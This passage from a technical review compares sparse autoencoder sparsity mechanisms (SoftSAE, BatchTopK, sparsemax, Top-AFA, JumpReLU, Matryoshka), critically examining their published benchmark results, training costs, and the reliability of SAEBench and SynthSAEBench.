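| Measure | SAE | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
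|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | SoftSAE | 0.299 | 0.226 | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.116 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| | TopK | 0.255 | 0.275 | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.105 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.110 |
| Splitting (lower is better) | SoftSAE | 2.385 | 1.346 | 1.000 | 1.115 | 1.308 |
| | BatchTopK | 2.885 | 1.808 | 1.038 | 1.038 | 1.308 |
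| | TopK | 3.038 | 2.154 | 1.231 | 1.000 | 1.115 |
| | Matryoshka | 1.115 | 1.038 | 1.154 | 1.308 | 1.231 |
| Removing a misleading association (higher is better) | SoftSAE | 0.107 | 0.139 | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.178 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| | TopK | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.131 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.178 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Affecting one class only (higher is better) | SoftSAE | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.060 | 0.250 |
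| | BatchTopK | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.062 |
| | TopK | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.065 | 0.174 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.178 |

SoftSAE's clearest advantage is in absorption, where it beat BatchTopK at every target and TopK at every target except 20. More active latents tend to reduce absorption, but SoftSAE had fewer than BatchTopK at the three lowest targets, so sparsity can't explain its lead over BatchTopK there.

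Splitting measures how many latents share a single concept. SAEBench tests this with the first letters of words, and the values appear to be averages over the 26 letters, since 1.038 is 27/26. SoftSAE split letters less than TopK and BatchTopK at the two lowest targets. At targets of 80 and above, most of the differences are only a few extra latents across the whole alphabet.

SoftSAE removed misleading associations better than both TopK and BatchTopK at every target except 80. The published scores come from switching off only two latents. Karvonen and colleagues focus on sets of 20 latents and report similar trends for sets of 5 to 50, so their check on set size doesn't cover sets of two.

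Stępień and colleagues describe SoftSAE as matching Matryoshka SAEs at affecting only one class of text, and surpassing them at the higher counts. In the table, SoftSAE surpasses them only at 320, where it scored 0.250 and Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.178. At 80, SoftSAE had the lowest score of the four methods, 0.017, compared with 0.065 for Matryoshka SAEs.

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption at targets from 20 to 160 and the best scores for removing associations at every target. They also select latents with BatchTopK, so within the recommended range, nesting the dictionaries improved these measures more than learning $k$ did.

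It is also unclear whether the learned $k$ produced SoftSAE's gains over BatchTopK, whose number of active latents also varies by input. SoftSAE trains with soft weights for most of the run, so latents just below the cut-off get gradients that a hard rule would not give them. Training with the soft operator and the same $k$ for every input would show how much the soft weights contribute. The published ablation instead removes the gradual changes in temperature and target, and this slightly reduced reconstruction quality on CLIP.

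### Training time

On one Nvidia GH200 processor, SoftSAE took about 6 hours on Gemma activations, compared with 2.5 for the baselines. On CLIP, it took about 2 hours, compared with 1.5 for the baselines. Stępień and colleagues attribute the extra time to the soft operator and warn that it becomes a bottleneck for large dictionaries, such as those with 65,536 latents.

A faster solver may help. According to Antczak and colleagues, earlier GPU versions found $b$ by repeated bisection, re-summing all the weights at each of 60 steps. Their replacement sorts the scores once and computes $b$ directly. For 16 vectors of 4,096 scores, it cut the forward pass from 7.6 to 0.1 milliseconds.

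The speedup depends on the number and length of the vectors. For a single vector of 10,000 scores, a forward and backward pass took 1.6 milliseconds with the new solver and 0.6 with the official LapSum code. With a million scores, the new solver was 18 times faster. SAE training processes many vectors of moderate length at once, which is closer to the first test than to the others, but Antczak and colleagues did not time an SAE.

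### Is the learned count more principled?

Stępień and colleagues argue that BatchTopK varies the number of active latents only as a by-product of competition within a batch, whereas SoftSAE varies it in a principled way. The argument has some merit, because BatchTopK ranks latents by the size of their scores, and a latent with a large score may improve the reconstruction only slightly. SoftSAE's predictor learns from the change in error, and during training its $\hat{k}$ doesn't depend on which other inputs share the batch.

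SoftSAE and BatchTopK differ less than this contrast suggests. The counts that Bussmann and colleagues measured for BatchTopK were systematic, and the peak at low counts came from the start-of-text token, where a low count makes sense. After training, BatchTopK applies a fixed threshold, so its count also depends only on the input. SoftSAE still uses score size to decide which $\hat{k}$ latents are active. It improves on BatchTopK only in how it chooses $\hat{k}$, and for that it relies on a small network's prediction, whereas a threshold counts the scores that pass it.

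The evidence that $\hat{k}$ follows complexity consists mainly of examples. Images with the lowest $\hat{k}$ tend to show one object, often a bird, on a plain background, while those with the highest show several objects or contain writing.

Stępień and colleagues also removed parts of images that had a high $\hat{k}$. Covering content with solid black rectangles consistently lowered $\hat{k}$. Smoother methods, such as blurring, filling the gap to match the background, and extending an existing dark border, lowered it more. They conclude that the predictor partly treats sharp artificial edges as information.

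So $\hat{k}$ responds to content, which a by-product of training would not obviously do. But it doesn't measure the amount of meaningful content, since it differs between a black rectangle and a careful fill that hide the same amount of a picture. This difference may be justified, because the SAE has to reconstruct CLIP's embedding, which may need another latent if CLIP represents the rectangle as one more object. The test can't distinguish this possibility from a predictor that reacts to edges even when they don't require more latents. Comparing $\hat{k}$ with the smallest $k$ that reconstructs each masked image's embedding to a fixed accuracy would distinguish them. Counting BatchTopK's active latents on the same images would show whether its supposedly incidental variation follows the same pattern.

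The comparison also omits JumpReLU, the most important baseline for this argument. Its thresholds are already trained on the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and they let that number vary without a separate predictor. SAEBench includes JumpReLU SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about the same size.

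## Sparsemax and Top-AFA: computing the count from the input's own scores

Sparsemax and Top-AFA compute a new cut-off for every token from that token's own scores, and the papers that build SAEs on them say this removes the need to choose a count. By contrast, AdaptiveK and SoftSAE train a predictor to choose $k$, and JumpReLU learns a fixed threshold for each latent.

### The sparsemax threshold

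*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduces sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, the function neural networks commonly use to turn a list of scores into probabilities. Unlike softmax, which gives every item a probability above zero, sparsemax can give some items exactly zero. It returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is closest to the original scores.

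Used in an SAE, it gives latent $i$ the value

$$f_i = \max(\pi_i - \tau,\ 0), \qquad \tau = \frac{\pi_{(1)} + \dots + \pi_{(k)} - 1}{k}$$

Here $\pi_{(1)}, \pi_{(2)}, \dots$ are the token's scores sorted from largest to smallest, and $k$ is the number of active latents. To find $k$, we can go down the sorted list. The latent in position $r$ is active if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{r} \big(\pi_{(j)} - \pi_{(r)}\big) < 1$$

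So a latent is active if the scores above it exceed its own by less than 1 in total. On token C, the second score, 1.8, is 0.7 below the first, so that latent is active. The third score, 1.5, is 1.0 below the first and 0.3 below the second, a total of 1.3, so that latent is inactive. The threshold is $(2.5 + 1.8 - 1)/2 = 1.65$.

| Token | Threshold $\tau$ | Values under sparsemax | Active count |
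|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| C | 1.65 | 0.85, 0.15 | 2 |

Token B's second latent only just misses out, because its score is exactly 1 below the top one.

The count depends on the gaps between scores, not their level, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. If the earlier token has ten patterns that each score 0.5 and its other scores are zero, sparsemax gives it ten latents, each with a value of 0.1, whereas BatchTopK gave it one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rely on this behaviour in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*. They argue that an input containing several concepts has many comparable scores and so gets many latents, while a purer one gets few. But a token that matches nothing in the dictionary also has comparable scores, all of them low, and if they were all equal, every latent would be active.

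Sparsemax trains with ordinary gradients and needs no straight-through estimator, because a latent's value falls continuously to zero as its score approaches the threshold. Martins and Astudillo note that the function is not differentiable at the points where the set of active latents changes, although Wang and colleagues call it differentiable everywhere. These points are kinks like the one in ReLU and rarely matter in practice. Inactive latents get no gradient through their scores, so they can still die.

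### Does subtracting the threshold count as shrinkage?

Sparsemax subtracts $\tau$ from every score it keeps, which turns token C's 2.5 and 1.8 into 0.85 and 0.15. The loss doesn't reward smaller values the way an L1 penalty does, and the decoder can undo a constant factor. If latent 1's decoder direction has length 5, a value of 1.0 on token A contributes the correct 5.0.

The decoder can't fully undo the subtraction, though, because the amount subtracted changes from token to token. For latent 3 to contribute 1.8 on token C, its decoder direction needs a length of 12. Suppose latent 2 scored 2.0 on this token instead of 2.5. The threshold would fall to 1.43, and latent 3's value would rise from 0.15 to 0.37. Latent 3 would then contribute 4.4, even though its own score had not changed. An encoder trained with sparsemax would learn different scores from these, so the example exaggerates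 the error.

The requirement that values add up to 1 is harder to work around. When only one latent is active, its value is always 1, so a token with twice as much of the same pattern gets an identical reconstruction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the reconstructions of an ordinary SAE as filling a cone, which extends without limit along the decoder directions, whereas methods that treat concepts as points can only reconstruct vectors inside a bounded shape with those points at its corners. To represent a pattern at different strengths, a sparsemax SAE has to mix latents, such as one with a short direction and one with a long direction. Some of the variation in its active count may therefore reflect the strength of a pattern rather than the number of patterns.

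So sparsemax avoids shrinkage in the strict sense but distorts values in another way. Wang and colleagues don't report the relative reconstruction bias, $\gamma$, which would show whether reconstructions are too small overall.

### The scale of the scores sets the sparsity

Because sparsemax compares the gaps between scores with a fixed number, 1, multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the count.

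| Token C's scores | Values | Active count |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.62, 0.27, 0.12 | 3 |
| Unchanged | 0.85, 0.15 | 2 |
| Doubled | 1.0 | 1 |

An encoder can move between these rows just by scaling its weights. The scale therefore controls how many latents are active, as $\lambda$ or $k$ does in other SAEs, but it is learned during training rather than chosen by the experimenter.

Hindupur and colleagues used this property deliberately in SpaDE, a sparsemax SAE from 2025. SpaDE gives each latent a learned point in activation space. The latent's score is the negative squared distance from the activation vector to that point, times a trainable scale. A larger scale makes the SAE sparser. They still added a sparsity penalty and swept its coefficient. The penalty weights each latent's value by the squared distance to its point, because the values always sum to 1 and an ordinary L1 penalty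 would have no effect.

SpaDE also provides the clearest evidence that a sparsemax count can follow the data. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters of artificial vectors, with dimensions 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. With one choice of settings, SpaDE's mean count of active latents on each cluster was almost equal to the cluster's dimension, but other settings gave different counts. Counts also rose with dimension in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so this is not unique to sparsemax.

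Wang and colleagues drop the penalty and train on reconstruction error alone. Their loss has no term for sparsity, and the final scale may depend on the starting weights, the learning rate and the length of training as well as the data. Their scores are also proportional to the activation vector, so doubling a vector's length doubles its scores and tends to give it fewer active latents, whereas longer vectors get more under L1, JumpReLU and BatchTopK.

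### A new architecture as well as a new rule

Wang and colleagues also changed the encoder and decoder. Their SAE uses cross-attention, a mechanism from the transformer networks behind most language models. Each latent has one learned concept vector $\mathbf{c}_i$, which determines both its score and its decoder direction:

$$\pi_i = \frac{(\mathbf{W}_Q^\top \mathbf{x}) \cdot (\mathbf{W}_K^\top \mathbf{c}_i)}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{W}_V^\top \mathbf{c}_i$$

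All latents share the three matrices, whereas an ordinary SAE learns each encoder row and decoder direction separately.

To separate the effects of the two changes, they ran an ablation on CLIP's image encoder, using SAEs with 49,152 latents. For each image class, they found the most frequently active latents, rebuilt CLIP's activations from those latents alone, and measured how often CLIP still classified the images correctly. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and includes their separate results for TopK and BatchTopK with $k = 32$. CLIP scores 67.3% with its original activations.

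| SAE | 10 latents per class | 50 latents per class | All latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 22.2% | 34.9% | 63.7% |
| Cross-attention, ReLU | 24.1% | 36.3% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary, sparsemax | 39.7% | 55.3% | 64.7% |
| Cross-attention, sparsemax | 42.1% | 59.9% | 65.1% |
| TopK | 32.6% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| BatchTopK | 27.8% | 58.5% | 61.1% |

Most of the improvement over the ReLU SAE comes from sparsemax. Sparsemax's advantage over TopK and BatchTopK is less clear. With 50 latents per class, an ordinary SAE with sparsemax does slightly worse than both, and only the version with cross-attention beats them.

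### Were the active counts matched?

On ImageNet, the sparsemax SAE had an average of 24 active latents, while TopK and BatchTopK were set to $k = 32$. Wang and colleagues treated 24 as an estimate of the right sparsity, retrained both baselines with $k = 24$, and tested them on Food101, a dataset of food photographs. The lower $k$ improved BatchTopK at all five numbers of latents per class and TopK at three of them.

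On one dataset, $k=24$ usually beat $k=32$, but the experiment tested only these two values, so 24 may not be the best choice. The experiment is more useful for comparing sparsemax with BatchTopK at roughly equal sparsity. With 50 latents per class, sparsemax scored 69.5% and BatchTopK 69.4%. Sparsemax led by 59.2% to 49.5% with ten latents per class, and by 80.0% to 75.6% with all latents. The sparsemax SAE also had the new architecture, which may account for part of its lead.

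A supplementary table of sparsity figures is hard to reconcile with these settings. Its L0 score seems to be the share of inactive latents, since the table marks higher values as better. The scores are 0.979 for sparsemax, 0.966 for TopK, 0.928 for ReLU and 0.814 for BatchTopK. In a dictionary of 49,152 latents, 0.966 would mean about 1,670 active latents, which TopK with $k = 32$ can't produce. If the shares are right, BatchTopK used almost nine times as many latents as sparsemax, so the counts were far from matched. In the same table, the ReLU SAE left less variance unexplained than sparsemax (9.8% versus 12.9%), but it had more than three times as many active latents.

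For language, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8, each on 1 billion tokens. They don't report how many latents were active with sparsemax in these experiments. The next table shows the squared error divided by a measure of the activations' size, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| SAE | 3,072 latents | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
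| ReLU | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| JumpReLU | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Gated | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.489 |
| TopK | 0.014 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| BatchTopK | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Sparsemax | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

Sparsemax has the lowest error in every column, but the errors don't follow a sensible pattern across dictionary sizes. With $k$ fixed at 32, a larger dictionary should reconstruct at least as well as a smaller one. TopK's error instead quadruples, falls to a sixth and rises again. The sparsemax error jumps at the same sizes, which suggests that something else about the runs or the evaluation differed between columns. Wang and colleagues published the same numbers in the conference version and don't explain them in either version.

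The baselines also look weak on prediction loss. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the ReLU SAE's reconstructions at 3,072 latents changed the loss by 4.7, which would multiply perplexity by more than 100 if the loss is in nats and the change is an increase. Wang and colleagues write that sparsemax did the least harm to predictions at every dictionary size, but in their table JumpReLU (1.30) and Gated SAEs (1.42) changed the loss less than sparsemax (1.52) at 6,144 latents on OpenWebText. The GPT-2 results are poor evidence that sparsemax chooses a better number of latents, because the counts are unknown, the architecture also changed, and the baselines are so erratic.

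### Top-AFA: stopping when the lengths match

Top-AFA takes its cut-off from the length of the activation vector. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, start from a version of Pythagoras' theorem. If a vector is a sum of directions of length one at right angles, its squared length equals the sum of the squared amounts:

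$$\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2 = \sum_i f_i^2 = \|\mathbf{f}\|_2^2$$

The length of $\mathbf{x}$, which we can measure, therefore gives the length of the correct list of latent values, which we can't. Lee and colleagues call this estimate approximate feature activation, or AFA. For each token, their rule works as follows:

1. Subtract a learned bias from the activation vector and measure the length of the result.
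2. Compute the latents' scores with ReLU, and multiply each by the length of its decoder direction.
3. Sort these contributions from largest to smallest.
4. Find the number $k$ for which the square root of the sum of the $k$ largest squares comes closest to the length from step 1.
5. Keep those $k$ latents at their full scores and set the rest to zero.

In the running example, suppose the activation vectors have lengths 5.0, 3.6 and 3.4, about what the strong scores alone would produce if the weak ones were noise.

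| Token | Input length | Combined length of the 1, 2, 3 and 4 largest scores | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.00, 5.01, 5.01, 5.02 | 1 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.00, 3.61, 3.62, 3.62 | 2 |
| C | 3.4 | 2.50, 3.08, 3.43, 3.48 | 3 |

The rule gives each token a count that suits it. As in TopK, it doesn't reduce the kept values, so the rule itself causes no shrinkage. The length of the activation vector doesn't affect the count, because doubling the vector after subtracting the bias doubles both the target and all the scores.

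But the count is sensitive to small errors, because weak scores add little to the combined length. If token C's length were 3.5 instead of 3.4, the closest match would be five latents instead of three. The count also depends on the scale of the scores. If the encoder halved token C's scores but the length stayed at 3.4, the combined length of all six latents would fall far short of the target, and the rule would keep five, the most it allows.

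To hold the scale in place, Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the reconstruction loss:

$$\lambda_{\text{AFA}}\,\big(\|\mathbf{f}\|_2 - \|\mathbf{x}\|_2\big)^2$$

This pushes the latent values up when their combined length is too small and down when it is too large. Training also includes the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

### When decoder directions overlap

A dictionary with more latents than the activation vector has entries can't have all its directions at right angles. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the directions are nearly orthogonal. If no two have a cosine similarity larger in size than $\varepsilon$, they prove that

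$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}{1 + \varepsilon(m-1)} \;\le\; \|\mathbf{f}\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}{1 - \varepsilon(m-1)}$$

where $m$ is the dictionary size and $\varepsilon$ is a measure of overlap, unrelated to JumpReLU's bandwidth. The upper limit only makes sense if $\varepsilon(m-1)$ is below 1. For their SAEs, which have 12,288 latents, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.00008. No such dictionary exists for GPT-2 small. A standard result in geometry, the Welch bound, implies that among 12,288 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.035 in size. With that overlap, the theorem guarantees only that $\|\mathbf{f}\|_2$ is at least about a twentieth of $\|\mathbf{x}\|_2$.

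The theorem covers the worst case, in which all latents are active and their overlaps add up. Real overlaps partly cancel, and only a few latents should be active, so matching lengths may work better than the theorem guarantees. But overlaps in trained SAEs can be large. Lee and colleagues use another geometric result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to estimate how little overlap a dictionary needs. Their estimate for 12,288 latents in GPT-2 small is a generous 0.50, and they found that trained decoders often exceed this limit.

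Suppose two latents each have a true amount of 3 and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The squared length of the vector is $9 + 9 + 2 \times 4.5 = 27$, so its length is about 5.2, while the combined length of the two values is only $\sqrt{9 + 9} \approx 4.2$. Top-AFA keeps adding weaker latents to close the gap, and the AFA loss pushes the two correct values up. With a cosine similarity of −0.5, the vector has a length of 3, so Top-AFA stops after one latent and leaves the other out. The count therefore depends on how the directions overlap as well as on how many patterns the token contains.

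### Two thousand active latents

Lee and colleagues compared Top-AFA with TopK and BatchTopK on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layers 6, 7 and 8. They report that it reconstructs better than both at layers 6 and 8. These are some of the results for layer 6:

| SAE | Setting | Mean L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | $k = 32$ | 32 | 0.063 |
| BatchTopK | $k = 256$ | 256 | 0.024 |
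| BatchTopK | $k = 1{,}024$ | 1,024 | 0.000165 |
| Top-AFA | $\lambda_{\text{AFA}} = 1/128$ | 315 | 0.132 |
| Top-AFA | $\lambda_{\text{AFA}} = 1/64$ | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| Top-AFA | $\lambda_{\text{AFA}} = 1/32$ | 2,037 | 0.000164 |
| Top-AFA | $\lambda_{\text{AFA}} = 1/16$ | 2,344 | 0.000185 |

Top-AFA's error at this layer is 0.000001 lower than BatchTopK's, with twice as many active latents. Low error is easy to reach at these counts because any 768 independent directions are enough to rebuild GPT-2 small's activation vectors exactly. BatchTopK's error falls about fiftyfold between $k = 512$ and $k = 1{,}024$, which lie on either side of 768. A decomposition into 2,000 parts has more parts than the vector it is meant to explain has dimensions, and a person could hardly read it.

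Closer to the range that researchers use, Top-AFA did much worse. With 315 active latents, its error was twice that of BatchTopK with 32.

Top-AFA still requires choosing a weight, $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$, for the AFA loss. Raising it from 1/128 to 1/16 increased the mean L0 at layer 6 from 315 to 2,344, so the weight controls sparsity, but less predictably than $k$ does. A weight of 1/64 gave a mean L0 of 1,110 at layer 6 but 1,973 at layer 8. Lee and colleagues recommend 1/32, a common weight for auxiliary losses. They acknowledge that Top-AFA improved on the baselines only when combined with the AFA loss, and that they can't yet explain why other weights do worse.

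Their tables also cast doubt on the GPT-2 baselines in the sparsemax experiments. For TopK at layer 8 with 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, Lee and colleagues report a normalised error of 0.082, while Wang and colleagues report 0.010. Lee and colleagues' TopK SAE needed about 512 active latents to reach 0.010, though the two groups may normalise the error differently.

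## The mechanisms compared: variation in count, shrinkage and training stability

The table below compares the mechanisms. Its last column gives the number of active latents for tokens A, B and C in the six-latent example.

| Mechanism | What sets the cut-off | Do other tokens affect the count? | Control of mean L0 | Source of shrinkage | Main training failure | Counts on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
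| TopK | Rank among the token's own scores | No | Set $k$ | None | Dead latents | 2, 2, 2 |
| L1 with ReLU | Zero, shifted by each latent's bias | No | Sweep $\lambda$ | Penalty on values | Dead latents | 1, 2, 3 |
| Gated | Zero, on a separate gate score | No | Sweep $\lambda$ | Penalty reaches gate scores only | Dead latents | – |
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each latent | No | Sweep $\lambda$, or aim for a target | None with an L0 penalty | Thresholds learn slowly | 1, 2, 4 |
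| BatchTopK, mutual choice | Rank among all scores in the batch | In training only | Set the budget | None | Dead latents | 1, 2, 3 |
| Feature choice | Each latent's quota of tokens | In training only | Set the budget | None | Forced activations, or quotas of zero | 1, 2, 3 |
| AdaptiveK | $k$ predicted from text complexity | No | Choose the range of $k$ | Negligible L1 term | Reconstruction error can't correct $k$ | – |
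| SoftSAE | $k$ predicted from the activation vector | No | Penalty on the batch mean | Soft weights, until the final phase | Information in tiny weights | – |
| Sparsemax | Gaps between the token's scores | No | Learned scale of the scores | None from the loss, but it subtracts the cut-off | Sparsity depends on a scale nobody sets | 1, 1, 2 |
| Top-AFA | Length of the activation vector | No | Weight of an extra loss | None | Far too many active latents | 1, 2, 3 |

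The L1 counts use the lowered biases from the earlier examples, and the JumpReLU counts use the thresholds from those examples. The example has no counts for Gated SAEs, which need a second set of scores, or for AdaptiveK and SoftSAE, which need a trained predictor.

Two methods can activate the same number of latents but choose very different ones, as feature choice and BatchTopK do, so a useful comparison has to consider which latents are active as well as how many.

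### SAEBench

SAEBench is the broadest comparison under one protocol. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types: ReLU with L1, p-annealing, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the mean L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, especially at a mean L0 between 40 and 200. They had the least absorption and the best scores on sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests removing a misleading association, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests affecting only one class of text. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than the other types.

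A variable count can't explain this result, because six of the seven types have one. Matryoshka SAEs differ from BatchTopK in their loss, which sums the reconstruction errors of nested parts of the dictionary. The first few thousand latents, for example, must reconstruct the activation without the rest. A latent for a general pattern must therefore stay on even when a more specific latent later in the dictionary could replace it.

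Comparing TopK with BatchTopK isolates the effect of a variable count. Stępień and colleagues compared the two on SAEBench measures at five targets in their SoftSAE experiments. BatchTopK had less absorption than TopK at two targets and more at three. On SCR, the two differed by at most 0.016.

### How far the benchmark can separate similar SAEs

Differences as small as 0.016 on SCR mean little. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. It used the spread of the scores to calculate how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

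| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the chosen fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The first test, sae-probes, is a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

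These limits come from one SAE, so they are only a guide for others. Still, SoftSAE's advantage over BatchTopK on SCR was at most 0.033, barely above the limit for that test. AdaptiveK's advantage in changing a chosen fact on RAVEL was roughly 0.3, well above the limit.

SCR and TPP scores can get worse as an SAE trains, which is a more serious problem than noise. Chanin tracked four SAEs through 1.5 billion training tokens, and both scores fell when the tests removed 500 latents. SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at its usual setting of 10 latents. On artificial data with known patterns, SCR correlated negatively with an SAE's true quality when the test removed many latents. Chanin recommends against using either test, and excluding them removes two of Matryoshka's five wins. His audit left out absorption because that test diagnoses one specific fault.

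Training also adds noise. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each. The variants could be distinguished with any confidence on only 7 of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, including SCR with 10 latents removed, a different variant scored best for each starting point. TopK and BatchTopK may well be about as similar as those variants, in which case one training run of each can't show which has better latents.

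### SynthSAEBench, where the true patterns are known

Nobody has a list of the patterns in a real language model to check an SAE against. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known patterns. Each pattern has a direction in a 768-dimensional space, a probability of occurring and a typical strength. Many patterns form trees, in which a specific pattern can occur only with a more general one. The number of patterns varies from vector to vector and averages 34.

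They trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs with 4,096 latents, at mean L0s from 15 to 45. They used five random seeds per setting and trained each SAE on 200 million vectors. Matching pursuit picks the latent whose direction best fits the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has taken $k$ steps.

L1 and JumpReLU SAEs have no setting for the mean L0, so an automatic tuner adjusted $\lambda$ during training. After each batch, it compared a running average of the count with the target, then raised $\lambda$ by up to 0.03% if the count was too high or lowered it by up to the same amount if the count was too low. At that rate, doubling $\lambda$ took at least 2,300 steps of a run of about 195,000. Once the count was moving toward the target, the adjustments were a hundred times smaller to avoid overshooting. Unlike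 JumpReLU's squared target penalties, the tuner responded only to the average, so it avoided penalising variation between tokens.

Two scores compare the latents with the true patterns. The first measures how closely the decoder directions match the true directions. The second, F1, treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching pattern. It combines precision, the share of the latent's activations where the pattern is present, with recall, the share of the pattern's occurrences where the latent activates.

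| SAE | Explained variance | Match with true patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best on both scores, with F1 up to about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| JumpReLU | Close to BatchTopK | Close to BatchTopK, with nearly identical F1 at L0 20 and 25 |
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor on both scores |

JumpReLU matched BatchTopK here, whereas BatchTopK usually performed better in the earlier comparison by Bussmann and colleagues. Relative to the length of the vectors, JumpReLU's bandwidth was about 36 times as wide here as in its original recipe. Part of its earlier disadvantage may therefore have come from its settings.

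SynthSAEBench has no ordinary TopK SAE, so it can't isolate the effect of a variable count. Matching pursuit comes closest to a fixed count because it takes $k$ steps on every vector, although it can choose the same latent twice. It reconstructed best, but its selection method also differs from TopK's in other ways.

More importantly, matching pursuit shows that reconstruction can improve while the latents get worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true directions overlap more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its F1 fell. It was using accidental overlaps to rebuild the vectors without finding the patterns that produced them. This matters for variable counts because most of the evidence for them is lower reconstruction error at equal mean L0.

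Shrinkage was also a poor predictor of dictionary quality. L1 SAEs did badly overall. But when the strength of each pattern varied widely, their decoder directions matched the true ones better than those of any other type of SAE, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why.

At a mean L0 of 15, BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents than at higher L0 values, and Matryoshka SAEs had many more, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. L1 SAEs with a gradual warm-up of $\lambda$ had no such problem, and JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents after some tuning. A shared budget makes the mean easy to set but doesn't guarantee that training will use the whole dictionary at that mean.

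### Adding noise before selection

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well three mechanisms work when random noise disturbs the scores before selection. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents and a target of 256 active ones on activations from a one-layer language model. Training could adjust the amount of noise from its starting level.

The stability of the selection was measured by running the same token through an SAE twice with different noise. The overlap is the number of latents active both times divided by the number active at least once. Choosing 256 latents at random each time would give an overlap of 0.067.

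| Starting noise | TopK: variance explained | TopK: overlap | BatchTopK: variance explained | BatchTopK: overlap | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: overlap | JumpReLU: mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | – | 0.951 | – | 0.921 | – | 270 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.29 | 0.769 | 0.21 | 0.785 | 0.71 | 270 |
| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.26 | 0.737 | 0.19 | 0.771 | 0.72 | 269 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.17 | 0.623 | 0.13 | 0.707 | 0.72 | 268 |
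| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.11 | 0.483 | 0.10 | 0.635 | 0.55 | 331 |
| 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.09 | 0.360 | 0.08 | 0.467 | 0.32 | 203 |
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.08 | 0.246 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.26 | 122 |

TopK and BatchTopK keep the same sparsity at every noise level because their rules fix the total number of active latents. JumpReLU's mean L0 fell to 203 and 122 at the two noisiest settings, and at the next noisiest it overshot the target by 30%. Baker and Li attribute the falls to noise pushing scores below their thresholds faster than training can lower the thresholds. They conclude that a learned threshold fails by losing control of sparsity.

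JumpReLU did better in the other columns. It reconstructed better than TopK and BatchTopK at every noise level, even when it had fewer than half as many active latents. Its choice of latents was also far more consistent. At the lowest noise level, where its mean L0 was close to target, its overlap was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for TopK. An automatic tuner like the one in SynthSAEBench might have kept the mean L0 closer to 256, but the experiment didn't include one.

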